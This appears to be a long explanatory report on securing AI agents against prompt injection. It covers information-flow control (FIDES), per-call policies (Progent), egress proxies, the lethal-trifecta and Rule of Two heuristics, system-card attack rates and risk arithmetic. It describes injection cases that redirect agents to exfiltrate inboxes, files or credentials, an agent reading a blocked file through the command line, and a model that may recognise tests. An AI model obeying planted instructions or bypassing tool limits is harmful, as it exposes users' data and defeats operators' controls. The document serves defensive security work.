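*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that FIDES, like CaMeL, builds on the Dual LLM pattern to keep untrusted data away from the model that plans. But the planning model in FIDES chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop, instead of writing a complete program in advance.

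Every piece of data in FIDES has a label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, the readers of a summary of both are:

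{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Software can check two rules before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the choice of action and its details are based on trusted data. The second, a confidentiality rule, lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The confidentiality rule does not stop an attacker from influencing the agent, but it limits who can receive the data.

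Once the planning model has read something untrusted, its later choices count as untrusted too, which would soon leave the agent unable to act. FIDES therefore puts untrusted tool results into variables, which the model can pass on without reading. If a user asks the agent to send three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model does not need to read the emails.

Some requests depend on the contents, such as checking three emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can give the emails to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. The planning model sees only that answer and decides whether to continue. An attacker might cause a false yes, but a yes cannot carry an instruction to forward the mailbox. A policy can therefore let the agent act on such an answer while forbidding it to act on free text from the same emails.

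Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one fixed type of attack. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The last result is strong evidence that the checks work as designed, but the researchers had given the system ideal labels, marking a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A customer has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The tested version also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

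The checks had a considerable cost even when there was no attack:

| Application | Tasks completed by an ordinary agent without checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In every application except travel, FIDES recovered some of the performance that the ordinary agent lost because of the checks. Many travel tools were allowed to run on untrusted data, so the checks rarely interfered with the ordinary agent there. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables in FIDES.

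### Progent: a rule for every tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work with existing agents and sits between the agent and its tools. It checks the name and details of each tool call against a list of rules, but doesn't track where data came from. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

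For the ticket agent, one rule could let the agent edit only the login code, and another could let it propose changes to only one project. Writing such rules by hand for every ticket would be impractical, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted.

The policy may have to change as the agent learns more. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list contained in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires the agent to read other emails and post a summary to the user's Slack account, so the language model proposes rules that permit both. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a tighter rule that permits posts only to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. No rule permits the agent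 to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent finishes the summary.

The language model that drafts these updates can itself fall for planted text. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to compare each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when:

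A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update must be approved by a person or a setting, so the agent's powers cannot grow without approval. The solver does not check whether a tighter rule is the right one. If planted text had supplied a false Slack name, a rule that allowed posts only to that name would also have passed.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without reducing the number of tasks completed. In this test, every expansion of the policy was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a security-minded person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. Shi and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at the model that updates the policy, which raised attack success only slightly.

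### An independent test with a small model

Narisetty and colleagues repeated that last experiment in June 2026 under different conditions. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that also wrote Progent's policies. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, paired each one with every planted attack for that application, and ran the whole test three times.

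In their adaptive attack, they presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping the policy model would add a rule permitting it.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Task success, no defence | Task success, Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
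| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent prevented most of the standard attacks, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the planted instruction made it sound less urgent, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. If so, the adaptive attack's low success rate partly reflects a weak attack.

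A single template would prove little even if it had been better written. Nasr and colleagues kept revising their attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack with Progent in mind and did not revise it. Their three runs gave similar results, but all used the same attack, so this shows only that the measurement is repeatable. They did not try an automated search, or an attack that uses only tools the policy permits. They say the result is consistent with Progent being a harder target than a filter but does not establish that it is.

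The choice of model also limits what the test can show. No attack succeeded in the office tasks even without a defence, because the small model tended to answer the user's question and ignore the planted text. Those tasks therefore cannot show whether Progent stops attacks, but they lower all the averages. In the banking and Slack tasks alone, Progent cut the mean attack success rate from about 39 to about 6 percent.

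The defended agent completed far fewer Slack and office tasks, and it needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found almost no drop in task success with GPT-4o, so part of the drop here may come from having a small model write the policies. A company that wanted to use Progent would have to measure both effects with its own model and tasks.

### Fewer tools, closed exits and absent keys

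Many useful limits don't require a research system. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes several that the company uses in *Zero risk isn't the job*. The starting point is least privilege. Anthropic built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but it could not edit or delete anything.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved this agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix, since no human had arrived. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that a company should base an agent's limits on what it can access, because a better model may use that access in ways nobody expected.

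An administrator can also remove individual actions from the tool list. An email agent might have a tool for drafting messages but none for sending them, and a records agent might have no tool for deleting records. This works as long as the agent has no other way to do the same thing. Clinton warns that an agent with a browser or a command line may still be able to delete a production resource. In November 2025, researchers found a similar weakness in Google's coding tool, Antigravity. Antigravity stopped the agent from opening certain files with its file-reading tools, but the agent read one through the command line. The ticket agent runs commands in its test environment, so the company has to restrict that environment as well as the tool list.

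Egress control is meant to stop stolen data from leaving. Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations "your strongest control against prompt injection". In the remote version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a separate program that relays requests. The proxy blocks requests to any destination not on the permitted list, and the agent can't reconfigure or bypass it.

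A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. When Claude Cowork uses a connected service, it sends the request without a credential, and the proxy adds the real one before forwarding the request. A hijacked agent therefore has no key to leak. If the software company set up the ticket agent this way, the database key would stay in the proxy, outside the test environment, and the company would not have to replace it after an attack. An attacker could still make the agent send requests through the proxy while the attack lasted, so the company would also have to restrict which requests the proxy accepts.

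Some products offer egress limits as a setting. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* restricts ChatGPT to saved copies of web pages, switches off its agent mode and research feature, and stops it from downloading files. OpenAI offers it to people who handle sensitive data and are willing to lose those features. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so the software company could not use it to protect a coding agent.

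### Which powers not to combine

Someone who has to judge an agent without test results can start by listing its powers. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker needs untrusted content to give the agent instructions, private data to steal, and external communication to send the data out, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

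Willison worries most about users who connect tools from several suppliers. Each supplier can secure its own product, but none controls the combination. A single tool can also have all three powers. GitHub's official connector, for example, could open private code, publish proposed changes, and read public reports that anyone could write.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other kinds of damage. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

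- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details, but asks for confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant can visit any website if its browser has no access to private accounts. An internal coding agent can change production systems if software filters out everything that untrusted people wrote. An agent's access may also change during a session, so that it can search the web first, then lose its external access before it opens internal systems.

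The ticket agent has all three properties. The company can't remove A without refusing tickets from outsiders. It can reduce B by taking away the database key and showing the agent only the ticket it is working on. It can restrict C by closing the network and having a developer review each change.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to one of the pairs Meta permits, because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data or systems. If the software company's code were public and the ticket agent had no keys, someone filing a ticket could still get it to propose a harmful repair. The objection is sound, so passing Meta's test is a poor reason to skip reviewing what the agent can change. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that users may confirm harmful actions without reading them.

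Both rules are also coarse because they treat a power as either present or absent, so a key to an empty test database counts the same as a key to the live one. They are most useful for finding agents that need closer attention.

### What an attacker can still do

A check is only as good as its policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. It adds that planted text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step makes that harder, but a setting that approves everything removes the protection. On a second benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that 3.9 percent of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the language model permitted harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely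 resembled those of legitimate ones.

Labels can be wrong too. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Policies also go out of date. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that Salesforce's agent product had a list of approved image sources, but one address on it had expired. Security researchers registered the address and received customer data from a test attack.

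An agent can cause harm using only the actions it is allowed to take. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing because, they argue, whoever controls the information can mislead a person in the same way. That is reasonable for a hotel recommendation, but the problem is more serious for the ticket agent. A repair that removes a login check uses the same tools and files as a proper repair. A rule can keep the agent out of the payment code, but it can't establish that an edit to the login code is safe.

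An attacker can also put false data inside an answer that the policy permits. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent sends the summary to the right person by the right route, and every check passes. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong in the same way, and an email address can have the correct form but belong to someone else. Policies can require trusted data for important details, such as the recipient of a payment, but not when the user wants the agent to take that detail from an untrusted document. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text. An attacker could try to use such an attack to make the ticket agent write a misleading summary for the developer who reviews each change.

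Egress control fails when a permitted destination accepts data from anyone. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor found that Claude Cowork's list of permitted destinations included Anthropic's service for developers, and showed that a hijacked agent could upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. Two months earlier, it had found that Antigravity's default list included a public site where anyone can collect incoming data. In both cases the limit worked as written, but the list named a website, and the attacker had an account there. A company can reduce this risk by checking the receiving account as well as the site, and by leaving out sites where strangers can receive data.

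Information can also leak through the agent's choices. If an agent opens one permitted page when a customer is in debt and another when they aren't, anyone who can see which page it opened can tell which is true. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to do so would block almost all useful work. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system. Ordinary products have the same weakness. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher, Ayush Paul, had obtained a user's name, home city and employer from Claude, although software limited which links it could open. Claude was allowed to open links from pages it had already visited, and the links it chose revealed the data. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

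### Does a strict agent remain useful?

People want agents because they can decide what to do from what they find. A limit that stops untrusted text from influencing actions removes some of that ability by design. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained. Sending three emails to a colleague is data-independent if the system can pass them on unread. The limit affects data-dependent tasks, such as carrying out whatever a to-do list asks for, because the right actions depend on what the list contains.

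About 43 percent of the Slack tasks in AgentDojo and 44 percent of the banking tasks are data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Passing on only structured fields, such as a date or an amount, also limits what agents can do, but less severely. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) recommends this but notes that agents sometimes do worse because they lose context.

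The objection has become stronger as models have improved. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which the software decides which actions can proceed without asking the user. An outside company attempted 720 attacks across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the three Claude models tested. A developer could reasonably ask why an agent should give up a large share of its tasks to protect against attacks that now fail so often.

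The designers of the stricter systems reply that the loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the model and is shrinking. FIDES on GPT-4o completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, the lead grew to 16 points, and FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 percent. CaMeL's loss of 7 points was smaller still. Costa and colleagues add that banks, hospitals and large companies need guarantees that training can't provide.

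This answers the objection for tasks that a user can specify in advance. A better model makes fewer mistakes with the variables, and the remaining loss may become small. But a better model doesn't help when untrusted text has to determine an important action, because the policy blocks the agent however capable the model is. Developers then have to loosen the policy or ask a person, and Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field.

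The auto mode result does not make the limits unnecessary either. It rests on an average of ten attempts per scenario, and Gemini 4 Argon's failures kept accumulating over hundreds of attempts. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package that disguises theft as a normal set-up step. He also noted that leading models have become very good at getting through firewalls when they believe an instruction comes from a credible source. He therefore wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

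Some limits also reduce the agent's usefulness far more than others. The ticket agent would remain almost as useful if the company moved the database key into a proxy, blocked network access except to a few destinations, and confined each repair to the part of the code that the support engineer names. Keeping the ticket's text away from the model that writes the repair would make the agent much less useful, since the text describes the fault. If the company adopts only the first three limits, it will close most of the routes for stealing data, but a person who reports a fault can still influence the code that the agent proposes.

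## How to estimate the risk that remains

The ticket agent can propose a harmful change to the login code even with its keys in a proxy and its network closed. To decide whether to accept that risk, the software company needs to estimate how often an attack would succeed and how much harm it would do. Developers publish attack success rates for their models, but they measure them on tasks they choose, against attackers who may be far stronger or weaker than the people who file tickets. The company therefore has to compare the conditions of each test with those its own agent faces.

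### Four questions about the agent

At Anthropic, Clinton's team asks four questions about every proposed use of an agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius?
4. What can the organisation observe?

If the agent takes in no untrusted content, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero and advises moving quickly. The actions an agent can take also depend on whose identity it uses. It can have its own account with narrow permissions, or it can use the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and responsible for the result. Clinton warns against letting an agent use a person's identity in systems that person isn't watching. To estimate the blast radius, the team multiplies scope (one file or the whole organisation) by severity (an annoyance or a true incident). This gives a rough ranking, not a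 monetary estimate.

Anthropic's incident-response agent did well on all four questions. It read only the company's own logs and Slack messages, so only an insider or someone with a stolen account could have injected instructions. The worst outcome the team could come up with was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel. Unexpected actions would have come to light within minutes. After a model upgrade, the agent began requesting code fixes from another agent, and the worst case became a code change containing a production log line. The four questions therefore need to be answered again whenever the model changes.

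The ticket agent does much worse, because outsiders write every ticket and a harmful change that went live would affect everyone who uses the application. An attack would also be hard to spot. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that after planted text has made an agent send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call", an ordinary request from one program to another. The software company would have to record what the agent had read as well as what it did.

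### How to read an attack success rate

A system card is a developer's published report on the tests of a new model. An attack success rate from a system card means little unless the reader also knows the type of task, the number of attempts and which safeguards were running.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is an early example of how much the risk depends on the task. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in its computer-use tests later that year. If the February test was the same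 size, the attacks failed in only three more scenarios with safeguards than without, which is too few to measure reliably how much the safeguards help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has results from several kinds of test.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | What the percentage counts | Injection safeguards off | Injection safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
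| Coding, replayed attacks | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 0.3% | Not reported |
| Graphical interface, replayed attacks | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 4.1% | Not reported |
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | Successful attempts, 10 per scenario | 2.64% (10 of 110 scenarios) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Graphical interface, trained attacker | Successful attempts, 200 per scenario | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
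| Coding, trained attacker | Successful attempts, 200 per scenario | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | Successful attempts, 200 per scenario | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |

The replayed attacks came from Gray Swan's public competitions. The trained attacker was Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool, trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. In the coding and graphical-interface tests, the safeguards were probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

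The percentage of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken can lead to very different conclusions. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut successful attempts from 56.87 to 12.80 percent, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38 without the probes. Probes like these therefore help a great deal against someone who files one ticket, but very little if that person can file 200.

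Results for one type of task don't carry over between models or tests either. Coding was the safe environment for Opus 4.6. For Fable 5.1, coding was the weak environment when Shade was the attacker, but the replayed attacks still worked better through the graphical interface than in coding.

Results with "safeguards on" can also depend on which safeguards were used. In earlier browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for the model alone, 7.6 percent with its old safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. A company that builds its own harness has to find out whether it gets the provider's safeguards and, if so, which version.

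Sometimes a different model answered than the one named on the card. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, Anthropic diverts it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64 percent of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests. For a customer who buys the two models and the classifier as one system, the relevant figure is the attack success rate for the whole system.

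The strength of the attacker made the largest difference. With its step-by-step reasoning on, Claude Opus 5 failed in 2.68 percent of coding attempts against the first version of Shade and in 90.93 percent against the second, on the same scenarios. Anthropic regards the second result as a stress test. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and each further attempt makes them more likely to be detected. The ticket agent's attackers will probably be weaker than Shade, but the company can't learn from the card how much weaker. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model had done about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, a description that fits both no improvement and a large one.

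OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 differ most by the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one version, Sol, failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks but on an average of 3.77 percent of indirect ones. The indirect averages for the Terra and Luna versions were 3.32 and 2.94 percent. Anyone choosing a model for the ticket agent needs the indirect rate, which for Sol is about 75 times the direct rate.

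Anthropic's September card also reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash failed within 15 replayed attempts 9.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 across all tasks. The Claude models ran without their injection safeguards, while the others ran through public services that may have had some. The newer Gemini 4 Argon failed far more often against Google DeepMind's swarm, but those attackers had up to 320 attempts. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude, because each developer used different attacks and counted a different thing.

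Even a single benchmark changes over time. Claude Opus 5's original card listed a 2.0 percent failure rate within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September card lists 4.8 percent for the same model on the same benchmark, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and a company that switches to it needs new figures. All such tests are also open to doubt because a model may recognise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that in 43 percent of Anthropic's behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers saw signs that the model recognised a test and linked them to a choice it made.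 Those audits did not test prompt injection, and Anthropic gave little indication of whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse.

### From one attempt to many

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

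1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1 percent on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula predicts 9.5 percent after 100 attempts. Rounding could explain the whole gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06 percent rounds to 0.1 and leads to a prediction of 5.8 percent.

The formula doesn't match the results for the older Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. The formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

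The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose nine of ten scenarios are unbreakable and attempts on the tenth succeed 10 percent of the time. The average rate is 1 percent, so the formula gives 63 percent for 100 attempts. But attackers can break only one of the ten scenarios, so the true figure is about 10 percent. Whenever scenarios differ like this, applying the formula to the average rate gives too high an answer. Anthropic's tests show the same clustering. Of 2,800 attempts on Claude Opus 5 through a graphical interface, five succeeded, all in a single scenario.

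Real rates can also be higher than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the 50th attempt than on the first. An average rate can also include a rare text that nearly always works, and an attacker who has found one doesn't need many attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. When Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the cloud credentials stored on the machine 24 times. This was a direct injection, which is harder to resist because the instruction comes from the user.

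One ticket can also count as many attempts, because if its planted text gets into the agent's saved memory or the project's files, the harness loads that text again every time the agent starts.

### What zero successes can show

A test with no successes does not establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in 200 independent attempts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

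(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.015

If the true success rate were above about 1.5 percent, a test of this size would have produced at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. Lower rates remain plausible. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

The 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in coding are therefore compatible with a success rate of 1.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made 24 attempts in a year would have a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same caution applies to the browser result that led The Decoder to ask whether Opus 5 had solved prompt injection there. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 percent of scenarios, provided that those 129 are a fair sample of what a browser agent will meet.

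Repeating each attack does not lower the upper limit on the success rate in proportion to the number of attempts. In the browser test of Fable 5.1 with safeguards on, Anthropic made about 1,100 attempts, ten in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded. If the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the test is closer to 110 independent trials than to 1,100, and the upper limit is 2.7 percent rather than 0.3 percent.

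The limit also applies only to attackers like those in the test. A customer who assumed that the 2.68 percent figure for Opus 5 held for every attacker would have badly underestimated the risk from the second version of Shade.

### The ticket agent's numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The software company receives 2,000 tickets a month, or 24,000 a year. One in 1,000 contains an attack, which makes 24 attempts a year, and each succeeds in getting a harmful change proposed 2 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success in a year is:

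1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%

If a developer also reviews changes at an approval gate and stops 90 percent of the harmful ones that get past the model, the success rate per attempt drops to 0.2 percent and the yearly chance of a successful attack drops to 4.7 percent.

That last step works only if the gate fails for different reasons from the model. A harmful change disguised as routine maintenance may fool both the model and the developer. Suppose the developer catches 90 percent of all harmful changes but only half of the well-disguised ones, and only well-disguised ones get past the model. The rate per attempt is then 1 percent, and the yearly chance is 21 percent. If the company tests its reviewers with crude planted faults, it might never notice that they catch fewer of the well-disguised changes. Replacing the developer with a second language model could create the same problem, since attacks that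 beat one strong model often work on others. An egress limit is less likely to fail when the model does.

The result also depends on how many tickets are malicious:

| Share of malicious tickets | Attempts a year | Yearly chance, no gate | Gate stops 90% | Gate stops 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 4.7% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 38% | 4.7% | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 240 | 99% | 38% | 91% |

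This share is the figure the company is least likely to know. Tests for system cards begin with an attack that has already reached the model, so they can't show how often attacks arrive. Clinton thinks the most likely threat for many organisations is a data leak from personal agents that connect separate systems without enough oversight. Clinton names prompt injection as another concern, but doesn't say how often either occurs.

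The company can also have staff check a random sample of its past tickets for attacks. If they read 3,000 and find none, the true share of tickets containing attacks could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for zero successes. The staff may overlook well-disguised attacks, and old tickets are a poor guide to what people will send once they know an agent reads them.

The 2 percent is just as uncertain. It happens to be close to the 2.05 percent for Fable 5.1 on coding tasks with probes on. If the company used the 12.80 percent from the stronger attacker instead, 24 attempts would give a 96 percent chance of at least one success in a year. The rate for replayed coding attacks, 0.3 percent within 15 attempts, would give a chance of about 0.5 percent over the same 24 attempts. All three calculations start from published results for the same model and the same general kind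 of work. The estimate for the ticket agent is therefore better given as a range, with a note on which attacker each end assumes. The range is more useful for comparing options, such as a gate against a tighter tool list, than for predicting next year's outcome.

### Likelihood against damage

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and companies give them more access. The risk can therefore rise even as the attack success rate falls.

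Suppose, again with invented figures, that a harmful login change costs the software company $2 million. Without the gate, the company can expect 0.48 successful attacks a year, or an annual loss of $960,000. A gate that stops 90 percent of those attacks would cut the expected loss to $96,000, and one that stops half would cut it to $480,000. The company could compare those savings with the cost of the developers' time.

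An average is a poor guide to rare and severe losses. A company can budget for a loss of $96,000 every year, but one that usually loses nothing and has a 4.7 percent chance each year of losing $2 million may not survive the year it happens. For damage on that scale, it makes sense to limit what the agent can reach first, because that limit still helps if the estimate of the attacker is wrong.

### Permissions that follow estimated risk

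Software can also keep a running estimate of the risk while the agent works. A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the United States government, proposed measuring the risk of each access, adding it up over time and stepping in at a threshold. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) takes up this proposal for AI agents. In its example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service offline even though each restart is permitted.

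Before a task starts, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient of an email or the most the agent may spend. It also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens used. By default, each threshold is the level that 95 percent of past runs stayed within. Ordinary software then checks each call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would cross a threshold, the software holds it, asks the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half.

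On DTap, a benchmark covering 14 kinds of work, RATION cut attack success from 38.7 to 16.5 percent, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack than it had without a defence. In DTap's telecom tasks, explicit limits reduced attack success from 42.3 to 14.7 percent, and the tool list reduced it to 6.4 percent. Adding thresholds on the running counts did not lower it further. But on another benchmark, AgentDyn, the thresholds reduced attack success from 5.9 to 1.4 percent.

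The researchers also tested their own system, RATION, against two automated methods that revised their attacks. These methods succeeded in 12.0 and 15.7 percent of the telecom cases, mostly by altering the descriptions of tools, which the researchers had assumed an attacker could not do. After the researchers added a check that restored the original descriptions, each method succeeded in only 1.2 percent of the cases.

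RATION counts activity, which is an imperfect measure of damage. It could detect a ticket agent that suddenly reads hundreds of other people's tickets. But removing a login check takes no more tool calls than repairing one, so the thresholds would be unlikely to catch the change that worries the company most.

### Avoid, reduce, insure or accept

Once the company has a range for the risk, it can avoid the risk, reduce it, insure against it or accept it. It could avoid the worst case by keeping the agent away from the login code, or avoid the whole problem by not letting the agent read tickets from outsiders. But Clinton warns that when security staff simply refuse, employees connect agents without telling anyone, leaving no records and usually no way to switch them off. To reduce the risk, the company can use gates, narrower access and the other limits, counting for each only the failures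 it would catch independently. Insurance can repay some of the money, but it doesn't help a user whose account an attacker has entered.

Someone has to accept the remaining risk, and Clinton reserves that decision for people with the authority to make it. Anthropic's compliance staff use agents to help manage risk, but the results go to people who can act on them. Clinton recommends a live risk register backed by an executive council, and warns that a register reviewed once a quarter can't keep up with systems that change more often.

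At the software company, the support engineer who assigns a ticket shouldn't accept the risk of a harmful release by default. The head of security can prepare the estimate and might have the authority to accept the risk of leaking a single ticket. Accepting the risk of a $2 million loss probably requires the signature of an executive who is responsible for the application and its users. The written decision should give the estimated range, the assumed attacker and the share of malicious tickets used in the estimate. It should expire when the company changes the model or adds a tool.

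Clinton advises reviewers to look for the conditions under which they would approve an agent. Anthropic usually requires a gradual start, in which a small group uses the agent while staff watch the records before widening access. For the ticket agent, a few months of this would also give a first count of how many tickets contain an attack.

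## How to divide the security work between provider and customer

Before an executive at the software company can accept the remaining risk, the company has to know which of the ticket agent's controls it runs itself and which it relies on a supplier to run. Most proposals for AI agents start from the rule that cloud computing uses to divide such work.

### The rule from cloud computing

When a company rents computers or software over the internet, the provider secures the service and the customer secures what it puts there. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls these jobs security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud in *Shared responsibility*. According to its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS looks after everything from the buildings up to the virtualisation layer, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The customer looks after the operating system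 it runs on its share of the machine, its own applications, and the settings of the firewall AWS supplies.

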